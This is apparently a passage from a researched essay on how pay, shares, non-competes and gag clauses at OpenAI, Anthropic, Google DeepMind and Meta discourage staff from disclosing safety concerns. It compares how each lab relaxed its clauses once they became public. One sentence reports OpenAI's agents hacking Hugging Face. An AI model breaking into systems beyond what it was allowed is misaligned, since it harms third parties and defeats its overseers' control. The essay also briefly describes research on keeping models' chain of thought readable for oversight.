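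| The chance to sell his old shares | $6 million | 20% chance that the old lab excludes him from tenders, which halves what the shares are worth to him | $0.6 million |
| The value of his old shares | $6 million | 2% fall in the price | $0.12 million |

Publishing costs Ben about $3.2 million on average, even though the rival has offered to replace every share he would forfeit. Most of that cost comes from how the rival might react. The fall in the share price contributes the least, and would contribute even less if the essay went unnoticed.

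If Ben publishes while he still works at the old lab and has no other offer, a 50% chance of dismissal costs him $5 million on average. If the share price had stayed flat, it would have cost him $2.5 million. So when a lab succeeds commercially, its staff stand to lose more money by falling out with it, unless they have already sold many of their shares.

Ben's colleagues hold shares too. On Compton's figures, a 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost its employees more than $2 billion in total. A critic may reasonably expect some of them to be angry, and that could restrain her more than her own small loss would. But staff will have to get used to large swings unrelated to critics. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, a fall of 21%, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

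### Did stock options keep whistleblowers quiet?

The most direct research on this question concerns accounting. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) asked whether companies that misreport their finances give ordinary employees more stock options, and whether those options discourage whistleblowing. A stock option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it becomes more valuable as the share price rises. The sample covers 784 cases of alleged misreporting at 663 companies that shareholders sued between 1996 and 2011 (Athens CEO, *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few*, 2016). The comparison group was every other company in a large database of executive pay.

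The accused companies granted 14% more options during the alleged misreporting than companies that nobody had accused, and their grants dropped 32% afterwards, according to Fortune (2017). Among the accused companies, those without a whistleblower granted 78% more options than those with one.

This is consistent with companies using options to keep staff quiet, but other explanations fit too. A company that exaggerates its profits may also be growing fast or short of cash, and either would lead it to pay staff in options. Companies without a whistleblower may have had less wrongdoing for anyone to notice. In a published discussion of the paper, Sloan (2016) called the evidence intriguing but "largely circumstantial".

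Applying the result to AI labs requires further assumptions. False accounts directly inflate the share price, so exposing them is likely to lower it, but investors might ignore news that a lab had skipped a safety test. Options can also lose all their value when the share price falls, while ordinary shares lose value only in proportion to the fall. But lab staff have far more money at stake than most employees in the study, so even a small percentage loss could matter to them.

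### Poaching makes labs more secretive

A researcher who changes labs takes what she has learned about training models with her, and no contract can make her forget it. A lab that expects rivals to recruit its staff therefore has good reason to limit what each of them knows, delay their move to a rival, and warn them about talking to outsiders.

Google DeepMind's non-competes, which reportedly come with up to a year of paid notice, delay a researcher's move to a rival. They also make her less attractive to a rival that needs someone immediately, which weakens her outside option. A lab willing to pay her not to work for a year must consider her very hard to replace, but her value to the lab hasn't given her any freedom. During the delay, any warning she might want to give goes out of date, as do the lab's secrets.

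OpenAI and Anthropic cannot use non-competes in California, so companies there rely more on confidentiality. Axios reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. These are one side's claims in a commercial dispute, and they do not concern safety. But lawyers at other companies will notice that a job interview can lead to a lawsuit, and will probably tell staff to be careful with outsiders. A nervous engineer may apply that advice to journalists and academic safety researchers as well as to recruiters.

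Safety information is also hard to separate from commercial information. If a lab tests whether its model can help someone break into computer networks, the public could use the result to judge the danger, and rivals could use it to judge how capable the model is. When the lab restricts access to keep the result from rivals, fewer of its own staff learn about the danger, even if nobody at the lab intended to hide it.

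### Clauses that work without a court

Non-competes affect what people do even where no court would enforce them. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used survey data on 11,500 people in the American labour force and found that those with non-competes changed jobs less often, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. They were just as likely as others to look for work and receive offers, but they often gave the clause as a reason for turning down a competitor, even where it was void. Those who thought a lawsuit was likely were more likely to give that reason.

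Most workers do not know the law on non-competes, and it appears to make very little difference to what they believe. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that employees tend to believe that even clearly unenforceable non-competes bind them, and that this belief probably leads them to pass up better jobs. According to a review in the online journal Jotwell, about 75% of employees in states that enforce non-competes think the clauses are enforceable, as do about 70% in states that do not enforce them.

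Neither study looked at clauses that restrict speech. A senior researcher at a frontier lab can also afford a lawyer, which most of the workers in those studies could not easily do. But the lawyer can only tell her what a court would probably decide. Even if her lawyer expects her to win, she may still keep quiet because being sued by one of the richest companies in the world would be expensive and stressful.

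*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), the study that Dahl and Knepper described, provides evidence on speech itself. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr studied laws passed after the #MeToo movement that, in 2019 and 2020, stopped employers in California, New Jersey and Illinois from using NDAs to conceal various kinds of unlawful conduct at work. They included non-disparagement clauses in their definition of a broad NDA, because employers often combine the two. They then compared reviews on Glassdoor, where people rate their employers, before and after the laws, in those states and others, and in industries that used NDAs heavily and lightly.

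The version published in 2026 has somewhat larger effects than the working paper. Average ratings fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Reviewers wrote about 8% more about employers' faults but no more about employers' strengths. Ratings fell mainly at companies where they were already low, so the NDAs had been protecting the worse employers. In the working paper, reviewers also became 20% less likely to hide details about themselves, such as their job title, presumably because they feared retaliation less.

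A 6% fall in ratings is modest, and the laws covered unlawful conduct, while much of what worries lab staff is legal. Workers may also have responded partly to publicity, since Sockin and colleagues attribute 20% to 30% of the effects to news coverage of NDAs. Even so, the study is good evidence that ordinary confidentiality terms stop people from saying true and useful things about their employers, and it may understate how much those terms suppress more serious disclosures. *Building Human Capital*, a paper on workplace transparency, cites research by Cheng and colleagues (2025) in which limits on NDAs substantially increased safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers.

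### The next employer is a rival with secrets of its own

Researchers who leave a frontier lab can do the same work at only a few other places. Axios compares the industry to a tightly connected ecosystem. The companies compete for staff and customers, but they also invest in one another, buy one another's services and use the same cloud providers. A researcher who embarrasses one lab may therefore also embarrass an investor in the next lab she applies to.

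Whether a critic can find work at another lab depends less on the number of labs than on whether they judge her the same way. Suppose four labs could hire her and each has a 50% chance of rejecting her because she talked. If they decide for unrelated reasons, the chance that all four reject her is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If they all apply the same rule, such as never hiring anyone who has given internal documents to a journalist, then either all four reject her or none does, and the chance that all four reject her is 50%. This can happen without the labs conspiring, if each is trying to protect its own secrets.

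Fraud cases at large American companies show how badly exposing wrongdoing can damage a career. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news articles on each case to identify who first exposed it. Employees did so in 27 of the cases they examined in detail. More than a third of these employees concealed their identity. Of those whose names became known, 82% said they were fired, were forced out or had their duties changed significantly. Many had to move to another industry, and often to another town. The lawyer for a man who exposed problems at Xerox said his client would "never get a job in Corporate America again."

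The sample is small, since 82% is about 14 people, and the figures depend partly on what the whistleblowers alleged. The sample also leaves out anyone who complained but never became part of a major case. But these whistleblowers had weighed the risks and decided to go ahead. Employees who expected even worse treatment presumably stayed silent, so the consequences of speaking may be worse than these cases suggest.

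Anthropic hired Jan Leike after he criticized OpenAI, which is the obvious counterexample, but his criticism was general and disclosed no test results. Anonymity would give little protection to someone who did disclose test results, because perhaps only a dozen people saw a particular test, while thousands of employees could plausibly have written an anonymous Glassdoor review.

Money can also encourage people to speak. American law lets someone who exposes fraud against the government collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where such rewards are often available, and 14% elsewhere. Successful claimants whose cases had settled received $46.7 million on average, close to the average Anthropic employee's holding when the company listed. A comparable reward might offset what a lab researcher stands to lose, but these rewards apply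 only to fraud against the government.

### Whether high pay attracts quieter people

If Dario Amodei is right to worry that recruits are coming for the money, rising pay could gradually change who works at a lab, leaving a smaller share of staff who would object to restrictions on speaking about risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 qualified people would join a lab for $1 million a year because they believe in its mission, and that raising pay to $5 million attracts another 400 who want the money. If the lab has room for only 100 and picks without regard to motive, about 20 of its recruits will be believers. If it grows enough to hire all 500, it still gets all 100 believers. Just as many people might then resign over limits on what they can say, or report a danger, as before, although a staff petition would attract a smaller share of the workforce. High pay therefore does the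 most harm when people who come for the money take places that believers would have filled. This has probably happened less than one would expect from the pay figures alone, because the labs have been growing quickly.

Staff who believe in their lab's mission may not be the ones who speak up, either. A researcher who thinks her lab is the most responsible one may keep quiet about its failures because a scandal would help less careful rivals. A colleague who came for the money doesn't have that loyalty, and he may have little left to fear once he has sold enough shares.

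It isn't clear how many people ever feel that secure. A financial adviser told Axios that engineers who are doing very well, with large shareholdings, often ask what would happen if their luck changed. Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave after the listing, in which case they would no longer answer to a manager there. Some people leave earlier, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic before his equity vested. This is the most speculative of the pessimists' arguments, because nobody has measured whether highly paid recruits are less willing to speak.

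### What the labs can say in their defence

Labs have good reasons to keep many things confidential. Anyone who steals a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Homewood and colleagues warn that such theft threatens a country's competitiveness and security, and that leaked know-how about developing models could do similar damage. To show that even trusted outsiders can be dangerous, they cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

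Confidentiality can also make staff more candid with one another. Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship among the risks of letting outside reviewers examine a lab's compliance with its safety rules. An engineer who expects her messages to appear in a newspaper might avoid writing that a safeguard is useless, and then nobody will fix it. Mint reports that Anthropic makes staff schedule their share sales in advance, partly in the hope that executives can discuss sensitive information with them more openly. Executives could hardly do that if employees were free to repeat the information outside the company.

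Partners need similar assurances. A cloud provider that shows a lab its unreleased chips, or a customer that lets a model work on its private data, will stop doing so if the lab's employees talk about what they see.

All of these are good reasons for an NDA. They give much less support to a non-disparagement clause, because a former employee who criticises her old lab using only published documents reveals no weights, private messages or customer data. If she lies about the lab, it can sue her for defamation, as the Financial Times' *The NDA boom is bad for both employers and workers* (2021) points out. According to Fortune (2024), lawyers also regularly encourage companies to use broad NDAs partly to discourage staff from revealing bad experiences at work.

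Defenders of non-disparagement clauses still have some reasonable arguments. To enforce an NDA, a lab may have to tell a court which secret the speaker gave away, which risks drawing attention to it. The lab can show that someone criticised the company without doing this. A lab may also be unable to answer a misleading accusation without publishing its confidential test results, and a defamation suit could take years. An insider's opinion can also convey inside information even if she discloses no facts. If the head of a safety team says she no longer trusts her employer, people will assume that she saw something alarming.

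The last answer also shows what the public loses, since an insider's opinion is worth hearing for that reason. Sockin and colleagues observe that workers often sign such agreements before they know anything worth disclosing, and that the other people who would benefit from the information have no part in the negotiation. A lab and a researcher can therefore both be satisfied with an agreement whose harm falls mostly on everyone else, even if the researcher was free to refuse the clause or was paid to accept it.

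Defenders can also warn that restricting these agreements may have unexpected effects. Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026) found in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* that after states weakened NDAs, affected startups hired fewer women and received less venture capital, apparently because the firms saw a greater legal risk. The same startups promoted more women. These results concern harassment law and small companies, so they support drafting any reform carefully more than they support leaving lab contracts alone.

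Labs could meet most of the defenders' concerns with narrower terms than a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. In a 2026 article on non-competes in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Starr wrote that less restrictive contract terms seem in many cases to protect companies well enough. A lab could likewise ban staff from revealing what colleagues said in private meetings but leave them free to criticise its conduct. If it feared a damaging interview just before a share sale, it could ask staff to hold back for a few months.

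## What labs did when their gag clauses became public

A secret gag clause does not hurt a lab's recruiting, because researchers cannot object to terms they have never heard of. Once the clause becomes public they can object, and if the optimists are right, the lab should then relax it because its researchers are so hard to replace. OpenAI relaxed its terms in May 2024, Anthropic did the same that summer, and Google DeepMind partly relaxed its terms in the autumn of 2026. But bad press or the fear of lawsuits might have led all three companies to make these changes even if their researchers had been easy to replace.

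### OpenAI, May 2024

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a general release. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed that the agreement barred them for life from criticising the company, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Signers also promised not to do anything else that might damage OpenAI's finances or reputation. If they did, they had unlimited personal liability for the harm, according to the online post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*.

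OpenAI staff who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when they left, or who signed and later broke it, could lose all the vested equity they had already earned. Companies that want a leaver's silence usually pay for it with something new, such as a few months' salary. Internal documents that Vox published in a follow-up report show that leavers had 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their equity. In two cases they had only seven days. When one of these people asked for two more weeks to review the papers, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

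The agreement bound former employees, and current staff would not normally see it until they resigned. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* dates the exit agreements to 2017 at the latest, while Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees that the equity provision had been in place since 2019. Most departing employees signed, but Daniel Kokotajlo refused. He had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than people), and he believed that refusing to sign had cost him a very large sum. OpenAI later said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. If so, he lost nothing by refusing, though he could not have known that at the time.

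Another former employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his equity and instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. Shares in a private company are worth little to someone who can never sell them, so the new threat was almost as serious as the old one. It also allowed OpenAI to keep saying, truthfully, that it had never taken back vested equity.

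Piper published her first article on Friday 17 May 2024, the week Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. People were speculating about why they had left, and she set out to explain why so few former employees would talk. After publication, OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change of policy. On Saturday Sam Altman apologised for the provision, said he had not known about it, and called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI. Both statements were about money, and neither released anyone from a promise not to criticise the company.

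The documents in Vox's follow-up report raised doubts about the apology. OpenAI holds staff equity through a separate company, whose incorporation papers gave OpenAI complete discretion to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and to decide who could sell shares in a tender offer. Altman had signed those papers in April 2023. Kwon, who said his team had noticed the problem about a month before the scandal, had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day rule in plain language. Chief executives often sign long documents without reading every clause, so Altman may have been telling the truth. It is much harder to believe that nobody in senior management knew, especially since OpenAI's representatives were pressing departing employees to sign that same spring.

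Vox's sources said Piper's first article caused a "firestorm" inside the company. Employees raised concerns, and some particularly disliked the link between non-disparagement and shares, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, answered questions about the agreements at the regular staff meeting on Wednesday 22 May. That day OpenAI told employees it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release most of those who had already signed. It wrote to former employees on Thursday, six days after the first article.

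In the memo, OpenAI promised not to enforce its non-disparagement or non-solicitation clauses, according to NBC Los Angeles. Neither Vox article had criticized the non-solicitation clauses, and one might have expected a company worried about poaching to keep them. OpenAI may have lost little by giving them up, however, because California law restricts such terms.

OpenAI released former employees from their promises not to criticise the company, except where the provision was "mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Companies seldom promise that to junior engineers, so those still bound are probably mainly senior people and those who left after a dispute, who may have had the leverage to obtain that promise.

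OpenAI also kept its power to decide who could sell shares. A spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell on the same terms wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. Piper wanted a firm commitment not to shut out critics. Former employees took part in the large sales of 2025 and 2026, but that does not show whether OpenAI would let a particular critic sell.

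#### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

After the reversal, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a formal complaint about OpenAI's agreements. In a letter dated 1 July 2024, they asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to act against the agreements, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They argued that the agreements broke SEC rules, which forbid companies to obstruct people who want to report possible breaches of securities law.

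Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa with a long record of supporting whistleblowers, wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask for copies of any revised agreements. He also asked how many times since 2023 employees had requested to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them. He seems to have thought staff might have needed permission. Five lawmakers led by Senator Brian Schatz also asked about the agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

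The complaint seems to have had no public outcome. It may have made OpenAI more careful about later documents, but by July the company had already released most of its former employees from their gag clauses. The SEC still punishes companies for such terms. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from whistleblowing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

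### Anthropic, summer 2024

*Neel Nanda's Shortform* gives the clearest account of Anthropic's terms. Nanda wrote that he worked at the company for six months, left in mid-2022 and signed a separation agreement in return for a cash payment. The agreement contained a non-disparagement clause that he had to keep secret. Anthropic did not threaten to take away anything he had already earned, and he had no equity. Looking back, he thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had never seriously considered refusing the money.

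Sam McCandlish, the cofounder who replied for Anthropic, said the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Employers usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, so many who resigned may never have seen the clause. One person who left in June 2023 said nobody had offered him such an agreement. The clause may have been ordinary legal drafting. A startup founder who joined the discussion wrote that both of his template severance letters, one from an investor and one from a law firm, had non-disparagement and secrecy terms. This makes it less likely that Anthropic meant to silence critics of its safety record, but the clause would restrict them just as much whatever its origin.

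Anthropic's secret non-disparagement agreements became public on the internet forum LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, wrote that he knew from private information that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign them. He compared them to OpenAI's, although he knew of no threat to vested equity in Anthropic's case. Other forum users, including current and former Anthropic staff, pressed for an answer. One current employee wrote that they would refuse to sign a non-disparagement agreement that had to be kept secret.

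McCandlish announced that anyone who had signed one of Anthropic's agreements could now say so, and that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. He described some of the earlier agreements as "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. One signer replied that their own had been very explicit about secrecy, and Habryka said the same of those he had seen. In a later reply, McCandlish no longer disputed that some had been secret. Like OpenAI, Anthropic said it would continue to honour mutual agreements. Nanda asked for a release and got one that covered all criticism, not only criticism about safety.

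According to McCandlish, Anthropic had been removing these terms from its standard agreements since 1 June, nine days after OpenAI's memo and before Habryka's post. If that date, which comes from the company, is right, Anthropic began the change before anyone had exposed the terms. Optimists could see this as the chain reaction they expect, but a company lawyer who had read about OpenAI could equally have made the change to avoid similar coverage. Either way, Anthropic does not seem to have promptly contacted the people who were already bound, since Nanda had to ask.

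In October 2024 Anthropic added a promise about non-disparagement terms to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks. It said it would not use these terms in ways that would discourage current staff, former staff or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns about the company, and would not keep any such clause secret. The promise still allows Anthropic to restrict criticism on other subjects, and people will disagree about which criticism is about safety. For example, a former employee who says the company puts revenue ahead of caution is criticising both its business and its safety.

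The promise is also part of a policy that Anthropic can rewrite. In an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to a process for staff to report breaches of the policy anonymously. It has revised the document several times since. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026, according to Anthropic, and version 3.4 (2026) replaced it six weeks later. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), which tracks changes to company policies, lists a text dated 14 August. The 2024 wording may not have survived all of these revisions, so an employee who wants to rely on it would have to check the version in force when she speaks.

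### Google DeepMind, October and November 2026

British DeepMind staff accepted their lifetime clause when they joined, so it restricted them during their employment and afterwards. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, published the wording from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK, he wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. British law overrides such a clause where it would prevent a protected disclosure, but Kirsch's contract did not say so. After the clause became public, some British staff checked their contracts and found it there, though it is not clear how many it covered.

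Kirsch first tried to change the clause from inside Google by raising it in a formal protected disclosure in September, but he says nothing happened. He resigned in October over Google's military work, as did Sofia Liguori, who told the BBC on 21 October that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. NDTV points out that she was breaking the clause by talking about the military work at all. Kirsch posted his copy the same day, so the public learned of the clause because two employees objected to Google's military work.

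Dozens of employees then discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel. Two of them spoke anonymously to *The Washington Post*, which also reviewed a contract. The two wanted Google to remove the clause from existing contracts to give them legal certainty.

On Friday 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had "recently" updated its terms for new hires and no longer restricted what they could say after leaving. New hires still may not criticise the company while they work there. Everyone else's contract stayed the same, so current staff have an executive's assurance that Google won't enforce the clause after they leave, but no new freedom to speak until then. The spokesperson did not say whether Google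 changed its terms before or after Liguori's interview, and if it was before, the protest cannot have been the reason.

Researchers who have been at DeepMind for years, and have seen failed tests or internal arguments over a release, still have the old clause in their contracts, whereas new hires don't yet know anything damaging about the company.

### The three cases side by side

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
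|---|---|---|---|
| What people got for their silence | Shares they had already earned | Severance pay, or a job outside the US | A job in Britain |
| Who was bound | Leavers who signed | People who took severance, and some staff outside the US | British staff with the clause, during employment and for life |
| How it came out | A journalist obtained the exit papers | A forum post based on private information | Two researchers who had resigned |
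| Pressure from staff | Complaints, and questions to executives at a staff meeting | Forum comments by current and former employees | A formal complaint, then a protest by dozens of employees |
| What changed first | Equity promise on the day of the article or the day after | Standard agreements, from 1 June by its own account | Promise to staff nine days after the BBC interview |
| Who gained | Most former staff, and future leavers | Signers with safety concerns, others on request, and future leavers | Leavers, by an assurance, and new hires, by a change of terms |
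| Who remained restricted | People with mutual agreements | People with mutual agreements, and possibly critics on other subjects | Serving staff, including new hires |

### Meta enforced its clause

Meta, by contrast, sought to enforce a non-disparagement clause in March 2025. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, had just published *Careless People*, a memoir highly critical of the company's leaders. Meta took her to arbitration, a private alternative to court, under the clause in the severance agreement she signed in 2017. An emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and to stop disparaging the company while the case continued. The order did not bind her publisher, and the book became a bestseller.

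Meta did not back down despite heavy press coverage. But unlike in the other cases, journalists were much more interested in what Wynn-Williams said about Facebook than in the clause. Meta also had more to gain from silencing a particular critic, whose accusations it disputed, than OpenAI had from holding hundreds of former employees to a promise that most might never have broken.

Meta was also not competing to hire her. She had worked on policy and left more than seven years earlier, so AI researchers might not have seen her treatment as a sign of how Meta would treat them. Researchers from rival labs, including many from DeepMind, kept joining Meta afterwards. They had many reasons to go, above all the money. But Meta could still attract scarce researchers after publicly enforcing a non-disparagement clause, which suggests that *f*, the share who would refuse to join because of such a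 clause, is small.

### Staff, the press or the lawyers?

The effects of publicity and staff leverage are hard to separate because staff learn from publicity what there is to object to. In the earlier example, a clause cost the lab $3 million a year if only 5% of its 300 researchers knew about it, and $60 million if they all did. A lab that valued silence at $40 million would keep the clause while it was obscure and drop it once it was in the news. The news coverage would have prompted the change by making researchers more likely to leave.

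A lab with easily replaced staff would have less reason to drop the clause. If losing a researcher cost $500,000 instead of $10 million, the clause would cost 300 × 2% × $500,000 = $3 million a year even if every researcher had heard of it. The lab would drop it only if keeping it cost more than $37 million a year in other ways, such as lost customers or lawsuits. The optimists' case therefore depends on whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have given way if their researchers had been easy to replace.

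Some of the evidence suggests that the labs were responding to pressure from staff. Almost all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave six months earlier, and the company had just lost both leaders of its superalignment team. Its executives' first concession protected people's shares but left the gag in place. They lifted the gag on the day they had to answer employees' questions in person. At DeepMind, an executive gave the assurance about leavers in reply to the internal discussion, before the press had reported it.

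But journalists were putting pressure on both companies at the same time. Vox published the documents with the executives' signatures on the day of OpenAI's staff meeting. Google's military work and its former employees' complaints had already been in the news for nine days, and *The Washington Post* may have been asking questions before the executive wrote to staff. The accounts of all three cases describe angry comments and questions, but not anyone threatening to resign over a clause or turning down a job offer because of one.

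DeepMind's staff also lost a much larger dispute that year, when Google kept its Pentagon deal despite the April petition and several resignations. Yet a few dozen people complaining about a contract clause won at least part of what they wanted in nine days. The most likely reason is that the clause was worth little to Google by then, while the Pentagon deal was worth a lot. This evidence suggests that staff at frontier labs can win freedom to speak when the company loses little by granting it, which is worth having but less than optimists hope for.

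OpenAI kept its exit terms from at least 2019 until they became public in 2024, even though it was already competing hard for researchers. The optimists can explain this, because signers could not warn anyone. DeepMind is harder for them to explain, because its clause was in contracts that staff had at least signed, if not read. Employees at one of the world's most sought-after labs apparently worked under the clause for years without noticing it or minding enough to object. Their scarcity gave them the power to object, but they looked at their contracts only after a television interview prompted them to.

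Legal risk explains less of the timing. OpenAI's terms were as open to legal challenge in April 2024 as in late May. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", and in 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American labour law, had severely restricted non-disparagement terms in severance agreements. That ruling does not protect supervisors, as IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024) notes. Yet when a former employee challenged the legality of OpenAI's terms, the company replaced one threat with another and kept asking him to sign.

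However, publicity can increase legal risk. A departing employee who receives a threatening letter may think that she is the only one and that fighting it would be hopeless. After Vox published the documents, hundreds of people could see that they had received much the same letter, and any of them could show it to a lawyer or a regulator. OpenAI's general counsel had good reason to want the problem fixed before anyone did. Concern about legal risk fits OpenAI's response better than Google's. Google changed the terms for new hires but left existing contracts alone. If its lawyers had been worried mainly about a clause with no exception for protected disclosures, they would have started with the contracts that contained it.

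The most plausible explanation is that publicity forced each company to respond, and that unhappy staff led OpenAI and Google to do somewhat more than apologize. Anthropic is a partial exception because it seems to have acted in response to publicity about another company. Legal risk probably made all three more willing to give way but did not determine when they did. None of the cases shows that a lab will give up something it values highly to keep its researchers.

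This reading may still be unfair to the optimists, because it relies only on cases that became public. If a sought-after researcher privately refuses to sign a clause and the lab deletes it, no journalist hears about it. A lab could even drop a clause for everyone after a few such refusals. Published cases would then exaggerate the influence of the press.

Competition may also have made people more willing to expose the clauses in the first place. Liguori and Kirsch publicly broke a lifetime promise, and OpenAI's former employees gave Vox hundreds of pages of documents. People who can easily find other work have less to fear from such disclosures. But Kokotajlo was prepared to lose a large part of what he had earned, which suggests he acted more from conviction than from a sense of security, and nobody has asked the others how much their job prospects mattered.

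### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The labs already have some of the best evidence on whether staff leverage drove their response, because recruiters often ask candidates why they turned down an offer. If refusals at OpenAI rose in the week after Piper's article and more candidates mentioned the exit terms, staff leverage would deserve more of the credit. If refusals did not change, executives were probably responding to something else. Exit interviews could provide similar evidence, though departing employees may not be frank if they hope the company will treat their shares favorably.

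Messages between executives would help too, and a lawsuit or a congressional inquiry could make them public. If a research director had written that her team was about to leave, that would support the optimists. Messages about customers, regulators or a coming share sale would weaken the optimists' case. Grassley asked OpenAI for its revised agreements and its record of dealings with federal authorities. Those documents would have helped to assess the legal risk but revealed little about pressure from staff.

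Who a lab releases can also suggest why it relaxed its gag clause. A lab that feared losing researchers would probably release the people its rivals most want, and might leave its office staff and contractors bound. A lab worried about the law would first release the people the law protects, for example ordinary employees before supervisors, or staff in one country before those in another. A lab responding to bad press would tend to make a simple, easily reported promise to everyone. OpenAI's release looks most like this, apart from its exception for mutual agreements. Google's special treatment of new hires looks more like an attempt to reassure candidates, who were now likely to ask about the clause and could still choose another lab.

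A clause that staff discovered but never took to the press would better separate the effect of publicity from that of scarce talent. So would a well-publicised clause at a company whose workers were easy to replace, which might include the firms that supply labs with people to label data and rate chatbot answers. If those firms drop publicised clauses as quickly as OpenAI did, scarce talent does not explain OpenAI's speed.

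OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all said that they will not enforce certain clauses, but these promises have yet to face a hard case. A company can easily keep such a promise while critics say things it can live with. A proper test would be a former employee using public documents to argue, a week before a share sale, that her old lab is reckless. By then the journalists who exposed the clause might have moved on, and the company would have to decide whether its remaining researchers would care if it enforced the clause.

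## What serving staff may say, and what has happened to those who said it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each promised not to enforce certain gag clauses against people who leave. Those promises do much less for serving staff, the people who still work at a lab. OpenAI can dismiss most of its employees without showing cause, and Google's new contracts still forbid criticism during employment. The law protects employees from retaliation for some reports of danger, but much of what researchers want to say isn't covered. A researcher who wants to keep her job has to guess what her managers will tolerate, mostly from what happened to colleagues who spoke.

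What happened to staff who spoke about risk has depended a good deal on what they said. Labs have tolerated general warnings about AI and calls for a slowdown, even when hundreds of staff joined in. Staff who wanted to criticise their own lab in detail have often left first. Contact with outsiders about a lab's internal work has been the riskiest for staff, at least since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around 1 October 2026, though the company and the researchers disagree about why.

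### General warnings

Researchers who say that AI might end in disaster are often saying no more than their chief executives do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Wiblin in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that in February 2026 an OpenAI engineer wrote on X that they could "finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing".

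Labs also seem willing to hire people who have given such warnings. In 2025 Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a paper on "chain of thought", the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer. They argued that reading it gives people a rare view of how AI systems make decisions, and that developers should preserve that view. Leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the co-authors, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI then hired both men. About a year later it dismissed three researchers, including Balesni and Korbak, after the two had raised the same concern about designs that OpenAI itself might use.

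### Two letters from staff

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The signatories called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. They included Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on OpenAI's safety team, who is credited with coining the term "pacing". In September, Amodei and Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

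The letter shows that staff can call for a slowdown in large numbers without losing their jobs. It is weaker evidence that they can disagree with their employers, because the two chief executives turned out to agree with much of it. A lab also has little to fear from an international slowdown that binds its rivals too. OpenAI's managers would have had a much stronger reason to object if the signatories had asked the company to stop training its next model while everyone else carried on. Signing together also made each person safer than signing alone, because no lab could dismiss hundreds of researchers at once without crippling itself.

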